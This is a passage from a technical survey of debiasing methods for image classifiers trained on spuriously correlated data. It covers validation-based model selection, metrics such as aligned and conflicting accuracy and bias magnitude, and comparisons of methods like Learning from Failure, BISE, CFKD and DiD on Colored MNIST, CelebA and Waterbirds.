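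Choosing checkpoints by accuracy on a biased validation set also skews the comparison, because it penalises methods that give up some bias-aligned accuracy to learn the target. However, it gives the score that someone with no bias labels and no unbiased data would get. Choosing by test accuracy gives the best score reached during training, but that person couldn't tell which checkpoint produced it.

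### Tuning for one mix of images and testing on another

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, varied the mix of groups used for tuning. They defined a weighted accuracy,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\, \mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}},$$

where $p_g$ is the share of images in group $g$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on that group. Setting $\alpha = 1$ keeps the original proportions, $\alpha = 0$ weights all groups equally, and negative values give rare groups the most weight.

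Suppose there are only two groups, with 99.5% of images aligned and 0.5% conflicting. The network with 100% aligned and 28% conflicting accuracy scores 99.6% at $\alpha = 1$, 64% at $\alpha = 0$ and 28.4% at $\alpha = -1$. The network with 62.5% aligned and 63.5% conflicting accuracy always scores between those two figures. Of these three values of $\alpha$, the second network scores higher than the first only at $\alpha = -1$.

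Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions of each method to classify hair colour in CelebA, one for each combination of three learning rates and three levels of weight decay, a penalty on large network weights. They then picked one version for each of seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. Test accuracy on blond men, who make up 0.86% of the training images, changed most for group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, three methods that use bias labels. The two methods whose accuracy changed least did no better than ordinary training, so being insensitive to tuning isn't enough to recommend a method.

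Learning from Failure's accuracy varied widely on both the rare group and the others. The setting $q$ controls how strongly its auxiliary network favours easy images. Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce the published CelebA results with the default $q = 0.7$. They got 86% accuracy on the rarest group but low accuracy on the rest. The best unbiased test accuracy came from $q = 0.1$.

This is a large change to the method. For an image whose correct label gets a probability of 1%, the factor $p_y^{\,q}$ rises from 0.04 to 0.63. The auxiliary network's training is then close to ordinary cross-entropy training, which removed the method's benefit on digits. A good setting for one dataset may therefore be a poor one for another.

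In their main comparison, Shrestha and colleagues chose settings by unbiased validation accuracy. Learning from Failure then scored 77.8% on CelebA, and ordinary training scored 80.3%. The results of Nam and colleagues instead imply that the method gains about 14 points over ordinary training. The CelebA scores of Shrestha and colleagues come from single runs, so the 2.5-point deficit is weak evidence that the method lowers accuracy, but they clearly did not find a gain of about 14 points. They recommend that researchers disclose any use of the test distribution for model selection and also report results for other tuning distributions.

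### How much can ten images tell?

The Align-Conflict score depends on a conflicting accuracy that often comes from very few images. If a network's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ independent images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At the 0.5% ratio, the BFFHQ validation set has only ten conflicting faces, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points. The Waterbirds validation set has six conflicting images, which raises the standard error to about 20 points. The BFFHQ test set has 1,000 conflicting faces, and its standard error is about 1.6 points.

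Comparing many candidates makes a high score by luck more likely. Suppose 20 models all have a true conflicting accuracy of 50%, and their errors on the ten faces are independent. The chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right is about two in three, so researchers could select a model that scored 80% by luck. Checkpoints from the same run make similar errors, so comparing 20 of them raises this chance less than comparing 20 independent models.

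The results on faces fit this explanation. With 10, 20, 40 and 100 conflicting validation faces, the Align-Conflict score raised conflicting test accuracy by 0.2, 1.5, 2.2 and 2.9 points. With 400, the gain was only 0.6 points, probably because the models' accuracy was already above 90%.

Scores on Waterbirds rose 19 points with just six conflicting validation images, so a small set can still help. The candidate models probably differed much more on Waterbirds than on BFFHQ. Across five runs of ordinary training with 0.5% conflicting images, conflicting test accuracy had a standard deviation of 16.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.4 on BFFHQ. Six images are often enough to distinguish a model with 20% accuracy from one with 80%, but ten aren't enough to reliably distinguish 50% from 53%.

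The 1.4-point spread on BFFHQ also doesn't include sampling error from the test set. All five runs used the same 1,000 conflicting faces, so if those faces are unusually easy, all five scores will be too high.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also call model selection unreliable when validation sets contain few minority images. In an experiment in *ShakyPrepend* (2026), the settings that minimise total loss differ from those that minimise worst-group loss. Tuning on worst-group loss helped the worst group when each run had 26,000 training points, but with 260 it could leave that group worse off than tuning on total loss. The paper recommends tuning on total loss when data are scarce. On strongly biased data, though, aligned images dominate the total loss, and the Waterbirds results show that even a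 very noisy measure of conflicting accuracy can be a better guide.

Pooling groups reduces the noise. In *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), when there were many groups, tuning on the mean accuracy of the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than tuning on the single worst group. Pooling is unavoidable for coloured digits at 0.5%, because the 30 conflicting validation digits can cover at most 30 of the 90 conflicting combinations, so most groups have no images to measure accuracy on.

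### Choosing a model without bias labels

Some recent methods replace bias labels with groups inferred from a model's behaviour. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) splits the validation data in two. It retrains the network's last layer on one part, then divides the other into inferred "environments" and chooses the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst environment.

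*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses the model's own group assignments to calculate a pseudo-worst-group accuracy. Training proceeds in rounds, and the method stops when this score falls below the best so far, $p^*$, by more than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n_{\text{worst}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the size of the worst group. The margin keeps the rule from reacting to small random drops. With ten images and a best score of 50%, however, it would be 31 points, so the rule would miss all but the largest declines.

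The inferred group assignments don't have to be perfect. On the UMNIST dataset, the pseudo-score tracked true worst-group accuracy less closely than on other datasets, but the selected models still reached 93.7% in the worst group. A bigger risk is that the inferred groups follow some other property of the images, and the rule would then select models for their accuracy on the wrong groups.

Seo and colleagues suggest building a less biased validation set with the same image edits that BiasEdit uses for training. This would work even when 0% of the real images are bias-conflicting. But if the system identified the wrong cue, the validation edits would be based on that cue too, so the validation set could not reveal the mistake.

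Selection that ignores groups can considerably lower worst-group accuracy. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) tested a rule that chose the strength of a training penalty without group information. Relative to matched comparison runs, the rule raised average accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points. With only five pairs of runs, the uncertainty interval for that loss extends from 3.7 to 21.6 points. The paper concludes that anyone selecting for worst-group accuracy needs group labels or a proxy they can justify.

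## Does a high bias-conflicting score show that the model stopped using the cue?

A high bias-conflicting score isn't enough to show that a model stopped using the cue, because the score also rises when the model gets better at recognising the target or learns to avoid the class that the cue points to. Aligned accuracy often separates these cases, but only for a cue that the researchers recorded. On digits with two planted colours, a model trained with Learning from Failure is about equally accurate whether or not the left-hand colour matches the digit, but its accuracy is 94 points lower when the right-hand colour doesn't match.

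### Three ways to reach 60%

Suppose a network goes by colour on a third of the images. On the rest it goes by shape, which it reads correctly 60% of the time. It then gets 40% of conflicting digits right. Three different changes would raise that figure to 60%:

| Network | Aligned | Conflicting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: colour on a third of images, 60% of shapes read correctly on the rest | 73.3% | 40% | 33.3 |
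| Reads shapes better: 90% correct, colour used as often as before | 93.3% | 60% | 33.3 |
| Ignores colour: 60% of all shapes read correctly | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Avoids the colour's class: reads 55% of shapes, otherwise guesses any digit except the one paired with the colour | 55% | 60% | −5 |

Aligned accuracy distinguishes all three. In the first three rows, the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy equals the share of images on which the network relies on colour. Better shape recognition raises the conflicting score by 20 points without reducing that share. In the last row, guessing among nine digits raises conflicting accuracy by five points and leaves aligned accuracy unchanged.

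Aligned accuracy doesn't always reveal whether a network uses the cue, though. In a two-class task, a network could recognise the target in 60% of images, follow the cue in 20% and contradict it in the other 20%. It would score 80% on both aligned and conflicting images, the same as a network that ignores the cue and recognises the target in 80% of images.

### Recolouring the same digit

Researchers can test more directly whether a network uses colour by painting each test digit in all ten colours, running the network on every version and counting how often the predicted digit changes. In the two-class example, switching the cue would change 40% of the predictions from the network that uses it and none from the other network.

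Planted colours make this easy to test because, as Vitry and colleagues point out, the colour of any sample can be modified. It also matters which digit the prediction changes to. If painting a green 7 red changes the prediction to the digit paired with red, the network is following colour. Other changes may only mean that some colours are harder to see against a black background. A network trained on randomly coloured digits would show how many changes to expect from visibility alone.

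Some experiments come close to this test. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) used red and green digits in two classes, and coloured the same test images in six ways to make six test sets. Any difference in accuracy between these sets must come from colour, but accuracy could stay the same if changes in individual predictions cancelled out. Kim and colleagues recoloured test digits with one training colour at a time and examined which digits the network predicted.

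Published accuracies also put limits on the result. Let $F$ be the share of digits whose predicted class changes when someone repaints them from their paired colour to a random other colour. If the test set's makers assigned colours without regard to shape within each class, then, apart from sampling error,

$$|A - C| \;\le\; F \;\le\; (1-A) + (1-C).$$

The lower limit holds because a digit that goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, must have changed its predicted class. The upper limit holds because two different predictions for the same digit can't both be right. Applied to results from earlier sections, the limits are:

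| Network | Aligned | Conflicting | Predictions changed, at least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ratio 0.5% | 100% | 28.2% | 72% | 72% |
| Group DRO, ratio 0.5% | 83.1% | 57.1% | 26% | 60% |
| Learning from Failure, ratio 0.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% | 1% | 74% |
| BiasEdit, ratio 0% | 96.6% | 91.3% | 5% | 12% |

The ordinarily trained model gets every aligned digit right, so colour must have changed its prediction whenever it gets a conflicting digit wrong, and the two limits are equal. For Learning from Failure, the accuracies are consistent with almost any amount of reliance on colour. The model may ignore colour and read shapes poorly, or colour may still change most of its predictions, with the gains and losses in accuracy cancelling out. High accuracy on both kinds of image is therefore much better evidence that a model has stopped using colour than two equal scores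 near 60%.

### A cue can be present without being used

Researchers can also train a second classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from a network's representation. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains the cue, but the network's predictions may not depend on it. Suppose a representation has one number for shape and one for colour, and the last layer multiplies the colour number by zero. A probe could recover the colour perfectly, yet recolouring the images would not change the network's predictions.

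De Moura Matos and colleagues tested a correction that penalises what a probe can read. Their method, BISE, leaves a trained network's weights unchanged and learns which neurons or filters to remove. It minimises

$$J = \mathcal{L}_r(\hat{y}, y) + \gamma\, \mathcal{I}(\hat{b}, b),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_r$ is a classification loss that gives conflicting images more weight, and $\mathcal{I}(\hat{b}, b)$ is the mutual information between the probe's guess and the true bias value. At a ratio of 1%, the formula for the weights makes each conflicting digit count 891 times as much as an aligned one. The table shows unbiased accuracy at that ratio on BiasedMNIST, a version of the digits with coloured backgrounds:

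| Extra weight for conflicting digits | Penalty on readable colour | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 91.9% |
| no | yes | 91.1% |
| yes | no | 96.0% |
| yes | yes | 96.1% |

The extra weight accounts for nearly all the improvement. But this comparison doesn't include the probe's accuracy after pruning, so the penalty may have left most of the colour information in place.

With both terms, the pruned networks scored 96.1%, 92.2% and 90.8% at ratios of 1%, 0.5% and 0.3%, compared with 88.9%, 75.1% and 66.1% for the full networks. Ordinary training therefore produced features that can distinguish digits quite well, even where the full network's predictions often followed colour. Removing the filters with the smallest weights never improved on the full network, so the gain comes from which parts BISE removes. BISE needs bias labels, and these scores also rely on an unbiased validation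 set to choose the pruning. Without using that set, the scores fall by up to 2.5 points.

The paper doesn't split these scores into aligned and conflicting accuracy, but high unbiased accuracy $U$ again limits how much colour can affect predictions. Switching between two random colours can change at most $2(1-U)$ of predictions, which is 8% for the pruned network at a ratio of 1% and 18% at 0.3%.

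### Finding and suppressing the colour concept

Vitry and colleagues look for parts of the representation that affect the network's mistakes. They use a factorisation that allows only non-negative values to break the activations of the last hidden layer into a few "concepts" per class. For each misclassified image, they calculate a gradient step that changes the activations, not the weights, to make the correct class more likely. They then compare which concepts are active before and after the step.

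A concept is suspicious if the step adds it to images of a class that the network missed and removes it from images that the network wrongly assigned to that class. Its score is the average of these two effects. For example, the step might add "red" to a blue 1 that the network missed and remove "red" from a red 4 that the network misclassified as a 1.

On coloured digits with a ratio of 5%, this worked well as a detector. The decomposition consistently produced a concept close to the colour direction, and networks trained without the correlation produced none. An automatic labelling model usually included the planted colour in its top five labels for the suspicious concepts. The exception was the digit 9, which was coloured grey and had no suspicious concept in any of ten runs. The network may have treated grey as a default.

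Suppressing the concepts was less successful. The unmodified network got 31.2% right in its worst combination of digit and colour. After suppression, this accuracy fell to 23.0%, 15.0% or 30.4%, depending on whether the images used to find the concepts had the training bias, no bias or different colour pairings. Removing the same number of random concepts lowered it further, to 11.1%, 4.6% and 19.1%. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and shape are entangled in the representation, so that removing the colour direction also removes information about the digit.

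The same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds, and from 43.4% to 53.8% for blond hair in CelebA. Random removal gave 43.7% on Waterbirds and 45.4% on CelebA. But the CelebA concepts correlated only weakly with gender, and some seemed to capture the shape and length of hair, so the higher CelebA score is weak evidence that the network stopped using gender as a whole.

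### Corrections with eight conflicting images per group

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on datasets with very few conflicting images:

- Squares contains synthetic images of a small square. Its brightness is the target and the brightness of the background is the cue.
- CelebA Smiling has a planted watermark whose opacity goes with smiling.
- CelebA Blond uses gender as the cue for hair colour.
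- Camelyon17 contains tissue images from two hospitals. The target is cancer and the cue is each hospital's colour cast.
- Follicles contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles. The target is their stage of growth, and their size is a natural shortcut.

Each dataset except Follicles has two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the class in 98% of images, and the two conflicting groups have eight training images each. In the asymmetric version, the cue is evenly split in one class but almost constant in the other, leaving only one group of eight training images.

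All five methods start from the same trained, biased ResNet-18. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group, while Group DRO updates every layer.

Two other methods first estimate a direction $v$ in the representation that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC replaces each image's activation $a$ with

$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z,$$

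where $z$ is the mean activation of images without the cue. All images then have the same value along $v$. RR-ClArC keeps the activations but adds a training penalty, $(\nabla_a f \cdot v)^2$, when the network's output $f$ is sensitive to movement along $v$.

The last method, CFKD (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation), edits each image until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edit probably altered the cue, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

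The table gives mean accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, with true group labels for the methods that need them:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
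| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

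CFKD did best in six of the nine settings, but its teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, gave it information about the task that the other methods lacked. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors.

DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage in most settings because it retrained on 32 images that the network had already learned to classify perfectly, which left almost no error to correct. On Follicles, it retrained on 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and it gained ten points.

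A higher mean didn't always come with higher worst-group accuracy. On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO raised the mean by five points but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%.

On Squares, Delzer and Bender also examined the decision rule directly by generating images across the full range of foreground and background brightness and plotting the network's predictions. With foreground brightness on the horizontal axis, the decision boundary is vertical if the network uses only the foreground (the target) and horizontal if it uses only the background.

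On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network's boundary was nearly horizontal. Group DRO's boundary was irregular, with about half of the conflicting images on the correct side and some loss of accuracy on aligned ones, and its 61.3% score came from a mixture of the two cues. CFKD's boundary was close to vertical, so its high score did reflect a rule based mainly on the target.

### When the group labels are estimates

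DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods need to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender repeated their tests with labels estimated by SpRAy, a method that measures which features contributed to each prediction and groups images with similar patterns. Each cell gives mean group accuracy with true labels, then with estimated ones:

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
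| Squares, symmetric | 52.1% / 52.1% | 61.3% / 64.2% | 78.6% / 76.1% | 79.6% / 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9% / 68.8% | 77.1% / 76.8% | 85.2% / 76.2% | 92.4% / 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5% / 54.0% | 56.3% / 59.6% | 65.9% / 64.6% | 68.7% / 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8% / 77.5% | 81.0% / 77.0% | 81.5% / 76.5% | 75.1% / 75.8% |
| Follicles | 82.7% / 76.1% | 79.2% / 73.5% | 76.6% / 78.3% | 79.8% / 68.8% |

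Most scores fell, and RR-ClArC scored below the uncorrected network on Follicles. The label errors aren't the only cause of these differences. On symmetric Squares, the estimated labels were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC's score changed by seven points, probably because two validation images per rare group are too few to choose settings reliably.

The labels were much worse for less obvious cues. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, and only 20% of them had the right cue label. It gave no usable labels in the four missing settings, which include both versions of Blond. On Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender, the intended cue. On Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few images rather than the intended cue.

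### Two cues at once

If a dataset contains a second cue, even the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy can be misleading. Multi-Color MNIST, which has separate left and right background colours, is an example. The table uses the four accuracies that De Moura Matos and colleagues list for each method, at ratios of 1% for the left colour and 5% for the right. Each figure for one colour is an average over matching and conflicting values of the other.

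| Method | Left, conflicting | Left, gap | Right, conflicting | Right, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | 80.9 | 51.2% | 14.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 51.9% | 0.3 | 4.9% | 94.2 |
| DebiAN | 46.3% | 51.6 | 55.8% | 32.5 |
| BISE with fine-tuning | 42.4% | 56.4 | 55.6% | 30.0 |

Someone who recorded only the left colour would see Learning from Failure triple its bias-conflicting accuracy and almost close the gap with its bias-aligned accuracy. The network would appear to ignore colour, but Li and colleagues found that it had switched to using the other colour.

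The problem is less obvious with DebiAN and BISE, which raise conflicting accuracy for both colours but more than double the gap for the right colour. When the left colour conflicts, fine-tuned BISE classifies 71.1% of digits correctly if the right colour matches and 13.7% if it doesn't, compared with 30.3% and 5.2% for ordinary training. Much of the improvement on digits with a misleading left colour therefore depends on the right colour matching.

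FFW, an earlier pruning method that uses unbiased training data, has nearly equal accuracy in all four cells, between 34.6% and 39.9%. Its plain average of 36.4% is the lowest among the methods compared, and ordinary training averages 58.2%. But if both colours were independent of the digit and of each other, FFW would score about 36% and ordinary training about 17%. FFW classifies digits poorly, but there is little sign that it is more accurate when the colours match the digit.

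Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, studied several cues in photographs as well as digits. They warn that suppressing one cue can increase reliance on another. Their CelebA experiment predicts gender, with lipstick and heavy make-up as the cues:

| Method | Lipstick, conflicting | Make-up, conflicting | Scaled Bias Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
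| Ordinary training | 89.1% | 84.7% | 0.37 |
| BAdd | 93.0% | 91.0% | 1.39 |
| GMBM, their method | 94.5% | 92.0% | 0.35 |

Scaled Bias Amplification is their own measure. Among test images with a given attribute, it compares the share the classifier assigns to each gender with the true share, giving more weight to rare attributes. BAdd, an earlier method for reducing several biases, beats ordinary training on both bias-conflicting scores but does far worse on this measure.

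That disagreement doesn't prove that BAdd relies more on a cue, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the predicted proportions. Suppose 90 women and 10 men in a test set wear lipstick. A classifier that mislabels five women and five men still predicts the right proportions. One that mislabels only the five men makes half as many errors but gets the proportions wrong. The scale is also unclear, since the printed formula can't produce a value above 1. The two conflicting scores rise together for BAdd and GMBM, so this experiment doesn't show the shift from one cue to the other seen on Multi-Color MNIST.

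Dwivedi and colleagues report results for BAdd and GMBM on digits with separate foreground and background colours. At a ratio of 1%, unbiased accuracy is 69.5% for BAdd and 74.6% for GMBM, but both have an amplification score of 0.32. GMBM's extra five points may therefore come from recognising digits better rather than from using colour less.

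## Do planted biases have the same shape as biases in collected data?

Planted biases often have a different shape from biases in collected data. In Colored MNIST, every training image has a colour that strongly predicts its digit, while in some collected datasets only a few images carry a strong cue, or the cue is weak. This difference affects how well debiasing methods work. Learning from Failure beats ordinary training by 17 points on bias-conflicting digits when all ten colours are predictive, but trails it by 27 points when only one is. However, researchers have measured the shape of the bias in few collected datasets, and at least one of those matches the benchmarks.

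### Bias magnitude and bias prevalence

In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) plotted a grid of how often each bias value occurs with each class. In the benchmarks, most images lie on the diagonal, because each class has its own bias value and all the values are about equally predictive.

The biases in two collected datasets looked different from planted ones. In COCO, a large set of photographs from the internet, skateboards tend to appear with men, but few pictures contain a skateboard, and the absence of one gives little clue to a person's gender. In COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants with an algorithm's estimate of their risk of reoffending, race and estimated risk are correlated, but much more loosely than colour and digit.

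To compare such datasets, Kuang and colleagues wanted a measure that applies to each bias value separately and accounts for how common the classes are. The share of images with a given cue that belong to the cue's usual class doesn't account for this. If 90% of all images belong to that class, the share is about 90% even for a cue unrelated to class.

Conditional entropy, which Nam and colleagues used to define a biased dataset, has a different weakness. Suppose 90% of the animals in a dataset are cats and 10% are dogs, but the proportions are reversed among pictures with a blue background. The entropy is the same in both cases, even though a blue background makes a dog far more likely.

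Kuang and colleagues therefore define the bias magnitude of a value $a$ as

$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\,P(y \mid a)\big) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it compares the overall class proportions with those among images that have the value $a$, and it is 0 if they are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The blue background has a magnitude of 1.76 nats.

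For ten equally common digits and a bias-conflicting ratio $r$, the formula becomes

$$\rho = 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{1-r} + 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{r}.$$

At a ratio of 1%, the two terms are −0.23 and 4.05, which gives 3.82 nats. The same calculation for other ratios, and for two equally common classes, gives:

| Bias-conflicting ratio | Ten classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.44 | 1.96 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 1.61 |
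| 5% | 2.38 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0 |

The magnitude is infinite for any value that never occurs with one of the classes. A colour that appears on just three digits, all sevens, would count as infinitely biased, so magnitudes for rare values need careful interpretation.

Bias prevalence is the share of images whose bias value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold $\theta$:

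$$\mathrm{Prv} = \sum_{a\,:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(a).$$

At a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS, compared with 1 for the benchmarks. Raising the share of bias-conflicting samples to 20%, as Lee and colleagues did, makes the colours in Colored MNIST less predictive but leaves their prevalence at 1.

### Images that are neither aligned nor conflicting

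Suppose red goes with the digit 6, and no other colour goes with any digit. A red 6 is bias-aligned and a red 3 is bias-conflicting. A blue 3 is neither, because a rule based on colour makes no prediction for blue images. Kuang and colleagues call such images bias-neutral.

The usual split into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images only works if every bias value is associated with a class. Applying it here would mean assigning blue a "usual" digit based on chance differences in the counts. Leaving out the neutral images is no better, because with a prevalence of 0.08, aligned and conflicting accuracy together describe a model's behaviour on only 8% of the data.

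### When can a bias be widespread?

Kuang and colleagues also argue that a strong, widespread bias needs conditions that collected data rarely meet. They prove two propositions for the case of two classes and a cue that is either present or absent.

If the presence and the absence of the cue both strongly predict the class, the cue must be about as common as the class it goes with. For example, if nearly everyone with a skateboard is a man and nearly everyone without one is a woman, there must be about as many skateboarders as men.

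The two classes must also be similar in size, in addition to having matching frequencies. As a class and its cue become rarer together, the cue's presence becomes more informative and its absence less so. Suppose 5% of X-rays show a disease, 5% show a medical device, and 90.5% of those with the device show the disease. The device's presence has a magnitude of 2.04 nats and its absence 0.07. At a threshold of 0.1, only its presence counts, so the prevalence of the bias is 5%.

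The first of these conditions is strict only for very strong biases. The proofs measure strength as a share of the largest possible shift in class proportions. For a class that makes up 10% of the data, the bounds allow the cue to appear in 9.1% to 11% of images if both values must reach 90% of the maximum, and in 1.1% to 53% if both must reach only 10%. Collected datasets can also have balanced classes, because the people who assemble them can discard images from the larger class.

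### Learning from Failure on rare and weak biases

To test methods on other shapes of bias, Kuang and colleagues built new versions of Colored MNIST, with coloured backgrounds, and of Corrupted CIFAR-10. They varied how many of the ten bias values were predictive and how often images with a predictive value belonged to that value's usual class. The first three rows of the table give accuracy on bias-conflicting images. The last row gives overall accuracy because the data there has no bias, and so no bias-conflicting images.

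| Bias in the training data | Digits, ordinary | Digits, Learning from Failure | Photographs, ordinary | Photographs, Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and widespread (ten values, 98%) | 48.5% | 65.6% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Strong but rare (one value, 98%) | 85.2% | 58.0% | 55.9% | 47.7% |
| "Weak and rare" (ten values, 50%) | 91.1% | 68.4% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% |

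Learning from Failure helps only in the first row. Kuang and colleagues found the same pattern for DFA, Lee and colleagues' 2021 method, and for versions of both methods that use BiasEnsemble. BiasEnsemble tries to remove bias-conflicting images before the auxiliary network is trained. On digits, it reduced the accuracy lost relative to ordinary training. With one predictive colour, it raised the bias-conflicting accuracy of Learning from Failure from 58.0% to 80.0%, still five points below ordinary training.

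A red background is equally reliable in the first two rows, but the ordinary network's accuracy on conflicting images rises from 48.5% to 85.2% when red is the only predictive colour. If all colours are equally common, the second training set has only a tenth as many conflicting images, so the number of counterexamples can't explain the improvement. More likely, the network has to learn digit shapes for the 90% of images where colour doesn't give the answer, and can then use those shapes on red images too. A cue that appears in few images may therefore do much less harm than the same cue in every image.

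### Why the method fails

Learning from Failure gives an image a low weight when the biased auxiliary network has a low loss on it. On the benchmarks, a low loss usually means that the image is bias-aligned. But when most images are neutral, the auxiliary network can't classify them by the cue, so it learns the digits themselves. Its loss on neutral images falls, and the method then gives little weight to the images that could best help the corrected network learn what a digit looks like.

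Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and confirmed that neutral images received low weights. Consistent with this, test accuracy on neutral digits with one predictive colour was 90.3% for ordinary training and 63.7% for Learning from Failure.

The low average weight of neutral images probably isn't the whole explanation, because there are so many of them. Suppose the auxiliary network's loss is 0.02 on aligned images, 0.1 on neutral ones and 4 on conflicting ones, while the corrected network's loss is 0.5 on all of them. If neutral images make up 90% of the data, they still carry 96% of the total weight. Differences in weight among the neutral images may matter more. A clearly written 3 with an auxiliary loss of 0.01 would get a weight of 0.02, while an oddly written 3 with a loss of 3 would get 0.86, so the corrected network would learn mainly from unusual or badly written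 digits.

This would also explain why Learning from Failure loses 24 points on unbiased data, where every image is neutral and there is no shortcut to correct.

### Hiding the target from the auxiliary network

Kuang and colleagues propose a repair called Debias in Destruction (DiD), which stops the auxiliary network from learning the target. For digits and objects, they cut each of the auxiliary network's training images into patches and shuffle the patches. This destroys the shape but preserves the colour or corruption. The corrected network still trains on intact images.

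DiD raised the conflicting accuracy of Learning from Failure on digits from 68.4% to 91.0% under the weak bias and from 58.0% to 90.5% with one predictive colour. On unbiased digits, overall accuracy rose from 70.2% to 93.2%. Most of this gain only brought the method back to the level of ordinary training. The exception is the digits with one predictive colour, where it scored five points higher than ordinary training on conflicting images, but 16 points lower on aligned images and slightly lower overall (89.1% against 89.8%).

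The repair worked less well on photographs, which a network can still partly recognise from colour and texture after shuffling. Its accuracy on unbiased photographs was 57.3%, more than ten points below that of ordinary training. The repair also depended heavily on patch size. With one predictive corruption, Learning from Failure's overall accuracy rose from 54.2% without the repair to 63.1% with patches 8 pixels wide. None of the other eight settings Kuang and colleagues tried, including other patch sizes and covering the centre of the image, exceeded 56%.

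DiD needs no bias labels, but the user must know how to destroy the target without destroying the cue. For hair colour in CelebA, Kuang and colleagues convert the images to greyscale. Shuffling would be a poor choice if the cue also had a distinctive shape, like a tube in an X-ray.

### Results on collected datasets

Kuang and colleagues also tested a related method, Just Train Twice (JTT), on three collected datasets. JTT trains a network, records which examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with extra weight on those examples. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and negation words are the cue for contradiction. CivilComments contains online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the cue for toxicity. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy:

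| Dataset | Ordinary | JTT | JTT with DiD | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 80.1% / 76.4% | 80.5% / 73.0% | 81.6% / 75.7% | 82.1% / 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 50.9% | 91.3% / 59.5% | 91.6% / 65.9% | 83.9% / 80.2% |
| CelebA | 95.8% / 45.6% | 80.5% / 73.1% | 86.9% / 81.6% | 92.0% / 91.5% |

These results don't support the paper's broad conclusion that existing methods can't handle biases in collected data. Compared with ordinary training, JTT without the DiD repair raised worst-group accuracy by nearly nine points on CivilComments and by 28 points on CelebA, though its average accuracy on CelebA fell by 15 points. Its worst-group accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training only on MultiNLI. Adding DiD improved JTT on all three datasets, which is better evidence for the repair than the synthetic results alone.

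### How strong is the evidence about shape?

Collected biases are not always weak or rare. Kuang and colleagues plotted heavy make-up against gender in CelebA and found the same diagonal shape as in the benchmarks. Apart from CelebA and COCO, their collected datasets contain tables or text, so the evidence from collected photographs is one correlation that resembles those in the benchmarks (CelebA) and one that differs (COCO).

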